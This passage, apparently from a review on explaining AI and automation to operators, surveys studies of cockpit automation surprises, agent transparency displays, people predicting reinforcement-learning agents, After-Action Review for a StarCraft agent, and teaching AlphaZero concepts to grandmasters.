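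However, reporting fewer surprises is weak evidence that a pilot understands the automation, because a pilot who sticks to familiar modes will also be surprised less often. In the simulator, experience made a major difference on only three tasks. One was predicting what happens when a pilot demands too steep a climb. All six trainees got this wrong, but only five of the 14 experienced pilots did. Most of the experienced pilots still did not answer correctly about the abandoned take-off, which pilots rarely have to perform.

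More recently, for *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain incidents in which the automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. When asked why an aircraft had turned sharply to join the radio beam leading to the runway and flown through it, 83% of pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. Only 21% did so for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits.

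Mauro and colleagues suggest that the first incident was easy to explain because a person flying by hand would overshoot for the same reasons. Pilots can get the right answer there by asking what they would do themselves, but that question doesn't help with the programmed descent, which depends on stored data and calculations they can't see. It also doesn't help when an aircraft doesn't respond to a new altitude because it has already begun to level off at the old one, since manual flying has no equivalent. Just under half the pilots explained this last incident acceptably.

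Captains in this sample had about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, but neither experience nor the source of their training accounted for the differences in their scores. The questionnaire tested explanations after the event, so it does not show how many pilots would have predicted the behaviour. Even so, these results give little reason to think that a few thousand more hours would close the gap.

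Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. This syllabus seems sensible because it would let a pilot work out unfamiliar cases, though their study did not test it.

The cockpit research also offers a reason for something like a debrief. In the Dutch survey, pilots listed a system malfunction among the causes of 63% of their most recent surprises. *Models of Automation Surprise* treats most of these as misunderstandings, because real malfunctions are rare. If that is right, many pilots blamed a fault when they had misunderstood the system, and so had no reason to revise their mental model of it. Sarter and Woods had already proposed ongoing training in which pilots would follow up on their own surprises and those of their colleagues.

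### Showing the reasons while the machine works

If weak feedback is part of the problem, designers can also try to make displays more transparent, so that operators see the system's reasons while it works. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out an influential model of such displays for the US Army Research Laboratory. They took its structure from the idea of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The model has three levels of information, illustrated here with an invented robot that carries supplies to soldiers:

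1. **What it is doing.** The display gives the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions: the robot is heading for the squad by the north road.
2. **Why.** It gives the reasoning and the constraints behind the plan: the direct route crosses a bridge that the robot is too heavy for.
3. **What it expects to happen.** It gives the predicted result and the uncertainty about it: the robot should arrive in 14 minutes, but mud may delay it.

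Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only two of the three: the proposed action and its expected result. They also stress that a better display should lower people's trust in an unreliable agent, because the aim is for people to rely on an agent only as much as its reliability warrants. They expect workload to increase, because operators would have more to read.

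*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed only the basic information from level 1, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. In three missions per block, the first-choice plan was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

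The National Academies committee reports that adding the reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. If these figures are percentage points, adding the reasoning led to about 0.9 more correct decisions in every eight, and adding uncertainty led to about 0.5 more. Trust also rose, but response times and workload did not.

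This is good evidence that an agent's reasons can help people accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. A display that only made people more willing to agree would have raised correct use and lowered correct rejection. But the agent's mistakes came from lacking information that the participants had, so the participants could compare its reasons with what they knew. An operator without such knowledge would have less to check the reasons against. Mercado and colleagues also measured choices between plans already on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone learned to predict the agent's next recommendation.

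### Misplaced trust and the cost of extra information

Explaining why an automated aid might err can lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. In an older experiment, reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. That explanation increased both their trust and their reliance, even when these were unwarranted.

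The same information could therefore correct underreliance on a good aid but cause overreliance on a bad one. One likely reason is that it made the aid's mistakes seem understandable without showing which answers were wrong. Mercado and colleagues' display instead gave reasons for a particular plan, and participants could check those reasons against the mission. This difference may matter more than whether designers call the information an explanation, and it remains an issue in later work on advice from machine-learning systems.

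Later studies broadly support showing operators more information, though not every addition has the same effect. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding uncertainty to a display did not increase trust any further. Knowing how unsure an agent is should sometimes make people more cautious, so this result need not be a failure. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review in which Wickens and colleagues examined 15 studies and found significant support for using transparency to help operators who lose track of a system they mostly monitor. The committee also found that studies varied widely in what they displayed, which makes it hard to tell which information helps.

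*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, includes a systematic review, written with colleagues, of 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, with no added mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers built the information into the main display.

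The dissertation also reports work on ships that steer themselves away from collisions. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 navigators interpreted displays from such a system. Extra information on the displays affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, found lower workload and better performance with greater transparency.

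The extra workload that Chen and colleagues expected in 2014 has thus not appeared in most of these experiments. A good display may save an operator as much effort in working things out as it adds in reading. But the National Academies committee cites one experiment in which uncertainty information increased workload, and others in which displaying an AI's confidence affected how long people took to decide. A pilot on a difficult approach may not be able to absorb another panel of reasons as easily as someone choosing between two plans.

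The committee also wants displays to warn operators when an AI is near the limits of what it can do, but notes that the AI may be unable to detect those limits. Its display could then show a clear goal, a sensible reason and a confident forecast that are all wrong. Operators would need to have learned from earlier experience where the system fails.

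## Predicting a game agent's next move, with and without explanations

Unlike cockpit automation, an agent that learns a game by trial and error has no rulebook to look up. Its choices come from numbers adjusted over thousands of games, and an explanation has to turn those numbers into something a person can use. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University tested two ways of doing this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They asked 124 people to predict an agent's choices and showed them the explanation for each choice only afterwards, so people had to apply what they learned from one decision to the next, as in a debrief.

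### Fourteen decisions and two kinds of explanation

The researchers built a small game so that everyone would consider the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and each turn it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

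The researchers excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. Each time, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how they thought the agent made its decisions.

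A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect an agent's estimates. The researchers made the maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measuring how much the agent's estimate changed. The more it changed, the brighter the object appeared. The researchers told participants that the maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall. A bright spot shows that a property matters, but not whether it makes an attack more or less attractive to the agent.

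Reward bars do show this. Before each move, the agent estimates how many points it will collect in future if it makes a given attack, with later points counting for less. It then chooses the attack with the highest estimate. Reward decomposition, the method behind the bars, splits that estimate by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is an action and *c* is a type of reward. Q_c is the estimate of future points of that type alone, and Q is the total across types. The agent had six types, which covered damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The bars are faithful explanations because they show the same numbers the agent adds up to choose an action.

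In the following example, with invented numbers, two of the six types are zero for every attack, so the table omits them.

| Type of reward | Attack big enemy fort | Attack small enemy fort | Attack enemy tank | Attack friendly city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 90 | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −20 | −70 | −30 | −40 |
| Town or city damaged | −10 | −10 | −5 | −80 |
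| **Total** | **120** | **80** | **25** | **−90** |

The agent attacks the big fort, and the bars show why, while the totals alone would not. Attacking the small fort would earn more points from enemy forts (160 against 150), perhaps because the tank would survive longer, but it also carries a larger predicted penalty for damage to friendly forts. If that penalty were left out for both options, the small fort would score higher, 150 to 140.

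### Better descriptions, erratic predictions

The researchers marked the descriptions against four basic points, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for subtler observations and deducted marks for errors. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none (F = 8.369, p = .005). If the explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 200 experiments. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars outscored those who had not (p = .012). The advantage for saliency maps was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .086).

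Predictions showed no such pattern.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly |
| 4 | 77% of all participants were wrong |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group without explanations did best and the group with both did worst |
| 10 and 12 | No group beat 25% |

Guessing among four quadrants would give 25%, or 3.5 correct answers out of 14, which is a lenient standard. The agent appeared to attack allies only when it had no alternative, so on a map with two enemies, anyone who had noticed this could score 50% by guessing between them. At the fifth decision there was only one enemy, and nearly everyone was right. High scores on such maps are weak evidence of what people had learned.

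Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the session, though the decisions varied so much in difficulty that hard ones late in the session could have hidden some progress. But if people had been learning to predict the agent from the explanations, the groups that saw them should have become more accurate than the group that didn't. The group without explanations was still the most accurate at the ninth and eleventh decisions.

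### Why a good description was not enough

Part of the gap arises because the tests awarded marks for different things. Participants earned a quarter of the marks for writing that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who made this point had seen reward bars, which display predicted scores. The point is true, but to predict which quadrant the agent will attack, a person also has to estimate the totals on a new map before any bars appear.

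*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper on the same experiment, analysed the reasons participants gave for their predictions. Some had tried to predict the agent's next explanation. The group with only reward bars did this 3.5 times on average, for instance by reasoning that a certain fort would have the tallest bars, compared with 1.0 for the group with only saliency maps. The reward-bar group also mentioned the current map less often than the group without explanations did (9.1 times against 11.6). Predicting the bars did not reliably make people more accurate, although it is a sensible strategy because the bars determine the move.

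The amount of information was a problem too. The screen showed 24 reward bars, and participants with both explanations also had up to four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had one. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. People who saw reward bars reported a higher mental load than those who saw only saliency maps.

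Participants could predict the agent's move correctly from a wrong idea of how it chose. At the sixth decision, one participant without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health and gave the low health as the reason, although the agent generally preferred healthier targets. Another participant, who had both explanations, applied the agent's general preference and got the answer wrong.

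Many people also predicted what they themselves would do. At the fourth decision, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and participants expected the agent to deal with the tank. But the agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had nothing else hostile to attack, possibly because none of its six reward types covered damage to enemy tanks. On all three maps with enemy tanks, people who had seen reward bars predicted better than those who had not. This is the best sign in the experiment that an explanation helped people anticipate the agent. However, the researchers singled out these maps after seeing the results and concluded that it "remains unclear" whether reward bars definitively helped prediction.

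### An agent that overestimated harm to its allies

The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. After training it seemed to attack allies only when it had to, yet it still predicted heavy penalties for harming them, even when it was considering an attack on an enemy. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to the learning method, SARSA, which updates each estimate after every move:

new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

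R_c is the reward of type *c* the agent has just received, *s′* is the new state and *a′* is the agent's next move. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount γ, which makes later points count for less, was 0.9.

The trouble came from *a′*. To explore the game during training, the agent made some moves at random, 90% of them at first and 10% by the end. Some of these hit allies. Suppose the agent attacks an enemy, and its estimate of the resulting damage to friendly forts is −10. It receives no penalty, but its next move is a random attack on an ally, with an estimate of −100. The new estimate for the first attack is

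0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−100)] = −18.

The estimate for attacking the enemy now includes a penalty for a blunder that followed the attack by chance. The random moves stopped when training ended, but the penalties remained in the estimates.

Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. Developers would want to hear about it in a debrief, since they might never discover it from the agent's moves alone. Knowing about it would help an operator predict the agent only when the exaggerated penalty changes the agent's choice, as it does between the two forts in the table.

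Dodge, Anderson and colleagues revisited the experiment in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021) and suggested a deeper reason for the poor results. People may have struggled to form a coherent mental model of the agent because it had no coherent model to convey. It had learned the value of each move but not how to predict what would happen next.

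They then built an agent that does look ahead, and compared explanations with and without its predicted future in two groups of 11 students. Students who saw the predicted future made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the other group. The result fits the suggestion but doesn't confirm it, because showing possible futures gives people more to talk about, and the researchers counted statements rather than correct predictions. Their next step was a structured review procedure to guide people through the explanations.

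Dodge and colleagues also argue that if the aim is to help people interpret an AI, people's descriptions of it may be a better measure than their predictions of its moves. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to adopt a system, but a pilot who must turn first still needs to predict what an uncrewed wingman will do.

### Tests with other agents

Fourteen examples in two hours is not much practice, and fighter pilots would know their own domain far better than these participants knew the game, so experience might make prediction easier. But the game had only four possible moves and allowed minutes to think about each one, so a realistic task would make prediction harder.

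A different type of explanation produced a clearer gain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues showed 120 people clips of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Some participants could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and the answers traced a causal chain from the action to its goal. For example, the agent built supply depots so that it could destroy more enemy units later. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". Those who had seen the causal chains averaged 10.90 points out of 16, with about 5.5 correct answers. Those who had only watched the game averaged 8.53 points, with about 4.2 correct. Explanations that only named relevant variables gave no significant benefit.

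These participants applied some of what they learned from explained decisions to new ones. The task made this easier because the agent had only four actions, and half the test clips used a causal chain that participants had already seen. Madumal and colleagues also had to specify the causal links by hand. Explanations may best help people predict an agent when its behaviour can be reduced to a few reusable rules. With reward bars, people have to find those rules themselves.

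Reward bars have continued to help people describe an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested them with 127 people watching driving agents and 159 watching Pacman agents. The bars helped people work out, for example, whether a driving agent put speed ahead of staying in the right-hand lane. The researchers did not ask participants to predict an agent's next move.

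Several newer experiments did, but let people read the explanation while predicting. In a simulated rescue game, 29 people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading a language model's explanation of its behaviour (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The best type of explanation raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold, which would take someone from 50% to 80% correct. The language model based these explanations on a decision tree that imitated the agent. When it worked from raw examples of the agent's moves instead, people predicted much less accurately, apparently worse than with no explanation. Participants couldn't reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts.

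Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, gave eight experienced strategy gamers a diagram of how the numbers of each type of unit affected one another. The gamers answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the diagram, but only four without it. The study was too small for firm conclusions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that when explanations covered how the agents in a team depended on each other, people correctly answered more questions about which tasks, if any, the team would do next.

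An explanation on the screen during a prediction gives people information they can use at that moment. These gains therefore don't establish that people would predict better after a debrief, when they can no longer see the explanation.

Longer exposure may not solve the problem either. Anderson and colleagues cite a six-week field study in which Tullio and others studied a system that predicted when office managers were open to interruption. Explanations helped users drop some misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed the same.

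## A structured review of a StarCraft agent's mistakes

The Oregon State researchers came to think that participants in their experiments had to work out how an agent chose its moves while also inventing a way to study it, because nobody had told them what to look at or in what order. Dodge and colleagues suspected that inventing a way to study the agent used up energy participants needed for understanding it. The team therefore adapted a military debriefing method into a step-by-step procedure for judging an AI agent, which they named After-Action Review for AI.

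The US Army devised the original after action review in the mid-1970s, and Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, describe it as the Army's primary method of giving units feedback after training exercises. A group reviews its own performance so that its members learn from one another. In the version for AI, one person reviews an agent that takes no part in the discussion, to decide when to rely on it. This is narrower than the squadron proposal, in which the AI would have to account for its decisions during the debrief.

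### The seven steps

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, set out steps for a facilitator, who runs the session, and an assessor, who judges the agent:

1. The facilitator explains the rules of the task and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches, then describes what happened.
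5. The assessor says why it happened, first from the game alone and then with the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor records a lesson about the decision, including what they would change and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from the whole session.

Steps 3 to 6 form a loop, which the assessor repeats for each decision under review.

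The agent had no brief to follow, so the assessor's own expectation takes the place of a squadron's plan. Mai and colleagues asked, "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" Here "should happen" could mean what the agent will do or what it ought to do. If the agent then does something else, the assessor may have misunderstood the agent or the agent may have made a bad move, and only step 5 offers a chance to tell which. A later experiment removed the ambiguity by asking what the agent would do.

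### An agent that looks two rounds ahead

The agent plays Tug of War, a game the team built inside StarCraft II. Two AI players fight along two lanes, and each has a base at its end of each lane. In every 30-second round, a player earns money and can spend it on extra income or on buildings in one of the lanes. Each building then produces one soldier per round, and the soldiers march and fight without further orders. The three types of soldier (marines, banelings and immortals) beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

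The agent uses three neural networks. One ranks the possible purchases by how promising they look. Another predicts the state of the game after both players have made a purchase. The last estimates the agent's chance of winning from a given state.

In each round, the agent keeps its own 20 most promising purchases and the enemy's 10 most promising replies, then predicts the result of every combination. If it stopped there, its score for a purchase *a* would be

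score(a) = min_b V(T(s, a, b))

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is an enemy reply, T predicts the next state, and V is the agent's estimated chance of winning from that state. The agent assumes the enemy will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, and it makes the purchase with the highest score. Suppose marines would give it a 90% chance of winning against one reply but 40% against another, while banelings would give it 60% and 55%. It would buy banelings, because their worst case is better. In practice, the agent searches a second round the same way, with fewer options, before it estimates its chance of winning.

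The explanation showed participants part of this search. In the main experiment, they saw a tree covering five of the 20 purchases: the two with the highest scores, the two with the lowest, and one from the middle. From left to right, each row showed the agent's purchase, the enemy's expected reply and the predicted next state, then the same steps for a second round. At the end of the row, a sentence gave the agent's chance of winning, and bars showed the probability of each of eight possible endings, because any of the four bases might be destroyed or might finish the game as the weakest. The chance of winning is the total for the four endings in which an enemy base is destroyed or finishes as the weakest.

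The tree doesn't show why the networks made their predictions, but a person can often recognise a false prediction without knowing the reason for it. Bases in Tug of War never regain health, so if a damaged base recovers in the tree, the agent has made an error. Reward bars gave people much less to check, because someone who sees 60 points forecast for damaging a fort can't easily tell whether 60 is right.

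### Ten faults in two decisions

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether the review adds anything to the explanation. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI. They assigned 33 to the review and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip. Everyone watched the same replay and saw the same trees. The researchers told both groups that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems in what it did.

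The trees contained ten faults, five at round 8 and five at round 15. All of them began as real errors, which the researchers found with scripts that looked for predictions that broke the rules of the game. In trial sessions, people rarely noticed the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten by changing numbers. One predicted state had 21 of the agent's marines in a lane where there should have been four at most. In another part of the tree, the agent had a more than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine, but a 0.1% chance if it bought two.

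The replay paused before each of the two decisions. Everyone predicted which lane the agent would build in and what it would buy, then watched the round. The comparison group answered one question about what the agent had just done. The review group also said why they thought the agent had done that and what they would change.

Both groups then had 10 to 40 minutes to examine the tree for that decision. The comparison group could move around it freely, marking and describing problems as they liked. The review group had to answer the what, why and what-to-change questions for every problem they reported, and could label each one. They also had to finish one row before starting another.

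Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing the error, with half a point for a partial description. Finding the same fault twice earned nothing extra. For each person, the researchers calculated

recall = points / 20

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

Someone who filed 13 reports and earned five points would have a recall of 25% and a precision of about 19%.

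| Average per person | With the review | Without the review | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | 1.43 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | 0.51 |

The review group did better on all three measures, though the difference in precision was only just significant (p = .046). Its higher recall doesn't seem to come from people reporting everything that looked odd, since that would probably have lowered their precision. Each of the ten faults was found by more people in the review group than in the comparison group.

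People with the review had 5.9 times the odds of finding any particular fault. Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely to find it, which overstates the result, because odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it. If 10% of the comparison group found a fault, odds 5.9 times higher would mean that about 40% of the review group found it, which is four times as many. Average recall was just under three times as high with the review.

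A threefold improvement is still large for a procedure that needs no new explanation technology. But the review group missed about three quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had chosen the decisions, kept every fault within view and made most of the faults bigger. Khanna and colleagues attribute this partly to the two-hour limit on sessions. The low precision may slightly understate how well participants did, since they could report anything they considered a problem, but a sensible objection to the agent's strategy earned no points unless it was among the ten faults.

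The researchers left only one fault at its natural size. The agent predicted different numbers of marines in one lane after purchases that affected only the other lane, although the lanes are independent. Nobody in the comparison group found this fault, which suggests that operators could miss similar ones in real use.

### Why the review may have worked

Both groups predicted the agent's purchases before seeing them, so the prediction step can't explain the difference between the groups. It may still have helped both groups. Dodge and colleagues included it to stop people from passively going along with the agent, but didn't test its effect separately.

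Only the review group had the labels and the rule about finishing each row. It also had more questions and spent significantly longer on both decisions. Any of these differences could have produced the result. The rule about rows seems a strong candidate, because the faults were scattered around the tree and a person who jumps about can easily miss part of it. If that is the reason, a simple checklist might work as well as all seven steps. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that goes through every row for the same length of time without answering the review questions.

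This matters less to someone deciding whether to adopt the whole procedure, since a review that works by making people slower and more thorough still works. The researchers expected the procedure to increase workload, but the two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly. However, about a fifth of participants did not complete that questionnaire.

Participants whose labels mentioned counting, game concepts or the AI's predictions tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. One person who wrote "battlefield counting issues" scored 12 out of 20. Khanna and colleagues suggest that these participants were auditing the tree by checking whether its numbers added up and obeyed the rules. Labelling may have helped them notice patterns, but people who already understood the faults would also have written better labels.

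### From finding faults to predicting moves

Khanna and colleagues measured whether people could find errors in decisions the agent had already made. They asked for predictions to get people thinking about the agent's reasoning, and didn't use them to measure learning. The design could still have served as a limited test of forward prediction, because everyone predicted the decision at round 15 after going through the tree for round 8. More accurate predictions from the review group would have been a first sign that the procedure helps people anticipate the agent's choices, although a single decision is far too little evidence to settle the question.

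Finding faults is closer to another of the four abilities, knowing when an AI will be wrong. An operator who learns that the agent sometimes wrongly predicts that a damaged base will recover might watch it more carefully when a base is weak. But this helps only if the fault recurs in situations the operator can recognise and changes the agent's purchase. A false prediction about an option the agent would have rejected anyway doesn't change what it buys. The participants also never played alongside the agent or chose when to override it, so the experiment did not test calibrated reliance or team performance.

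*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 11 students in the study by Mai and colleagues. The students thought aloud as they reviewed every third round of a game, with the tree on paper. Many found that the questions kept their thinking organised, and one said that understanding the tree made the agent's next move easier to predict. Only one said the review was unhelpful, because they already understood the agent from experience with strategy games.

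However, several of these students became sure that the agent was following a long-term plan. One felt "certain" that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, and the tree showed no such plan. An operator who believed in the plan would expect the agent to keep attacking that base and could be surprised when it switched lanes. The review helped the students form a clear account of the agent but did not ensure that the account was true. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their studies show "little to nothing" about whether people's mental models were accurate or useful.

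The team used the same review to compare explanations with and without the agent's predicted future. Three of the 11 students who couldn't see the predicted future criticized the agent's reasoning. They made four criticisms, all objections to its strategy, such as asking why it hadn't spent all its money. Students who could see the predicted future made nine criticisms, some of which identified predictions that had turned out false. Failed predictions are a better basis for anticipating the agent because they are evidence about the agent itself, whereas objections to strategy mostly show that a person would have played differently.

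But few people explored the tree in depth. Of the 21 students in that comparison whose screen recordings survived, ten only scrolled and zoomed, so they saw only what the researchers had chosen to display at the start.

### Later tools and a test with robots

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers chose which two decisions to review. An operator reviewing a whole game must first find the decisions that matter. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, extended the procedure to help operators find them. Their tool first shows a timeline of the game, including the health of the bases, the size of the forces and the agent's estimated chances of winning. The user picks a suspicious moment, goes through the prediction and description steps for that decision, and only then opens the tree.

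In the paper's example, an imagined user named Jane wants to know why the agent lost. She sees on the timeline that the enemy gained an advantage in the bottom lane around round 11. The agent had expected the enemy to buy one immortal there, but the enemy bought nine marines. Jane predicts that the agent will respond in the bottom lane, but it builds in the top lane. In the tree, she finds that the agent gave nearly all its options a 98% or 99% chance of winning, so it had badly underestimated the threat. She recommends more training for such situations.

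This is a plausible account of a good debrief, and an operator could use Jane's lesson at once by expecting the agent to neglect a lane where it is slightly behind. But the scenario doesn't show that real users would reach the same conclusion. It ends with advice to engineers, and XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, a catalogue of explanation tools, likewise presents the tool as a way for experts to find faults and report what they learn to engineers. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (2026) goes further and judges explanations by whether they help people repair an agent.

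No other group appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment. The closest later study, *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), measured team results, which Khanna and colleagues had not. In it, 66 people supervised two simulated uncrewed ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves but stopped for help at certain hazards, and they sometimes marked the wrong objects as targets. After one mission, an experimenter reviewed four events with each person, who then carried out a second mission on a new map.

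One group reviewed the events in a replay that used colours to show the vehicles' state and nearby hazards, another watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third had only a spoken account. Average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 on the researchers' scale. Team results did not differ significantly between the three kinds of review, so the extra information about the vehicles brought no clear benefit. The coloured replay seemed to help people who had started with a poor grasp of the situation, but that result was not significant either (p = .10).

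Dallas and colleagues did not include a group without a review, and they acknowledge that people may have improved because they had done the task once before. The experimenter also told everyone what they should have done in each of the four events, so people could have improved by following that advice without understanding the vehicles any better. During both missions, the researchers paused the simulation and asked what each vehicle would do next, along with other questions about the situation. They combined the answers into one awareness score, which rose from 22 to 24 out of 30. That result was borderline, and it leaves open whether people had become better at anticipating the vehicles.

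## Four chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

People reviewing the StarCraft agent could catch its errors because its predictions broke rules they knew. Errors are harder to spot when an AI is better at the task than any person, because a choice that looks like a mistake may be one that operators don't yet understand. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is better at chess than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters were among the best in the world at the task, unlike the novices who predicted a simple tank agent's attacks.

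### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these suggestions and estimates to explore possible sequences of moves, called lines. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts can be read from the network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts without knowing in advance what they were.

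The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. These disagreements point to ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, which are more likely to be complex.

For each position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. Every position along a line produces a set of activations, the numbers that the network's neurons compute. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the worse one at every step:

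v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

Here z_t⁺ is the set of activations at step *t* of the chosen line, z_t⁻ is the set for the worse line, and *v* is a list of weights, one for each neuron. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they separate the two lines. The researchers favoured weights that were mostly zero, because a concept should leave out anything irrelevant. When a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

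One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 neurons, so a search can easily find directions that separate a few lines in one position but mean nothing elsewhere. They therefore checked whether they could teach each candidate concept to another network. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated good lines from bad, and used some of these to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They tested this student on the remaining positions and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

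To find concepts that are rare in human play, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the version rebuilt from AlphaZero's games was always the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 in 1,000 candidates passed both stages.

Humans may have had these ideas before. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since a new idea may combine familiar ones such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses. They also found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different chess network. The network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell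 to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. There may therefore be usable reasons for an AI's move that nobody can easily state in a debrief.

### Puzzles before and after

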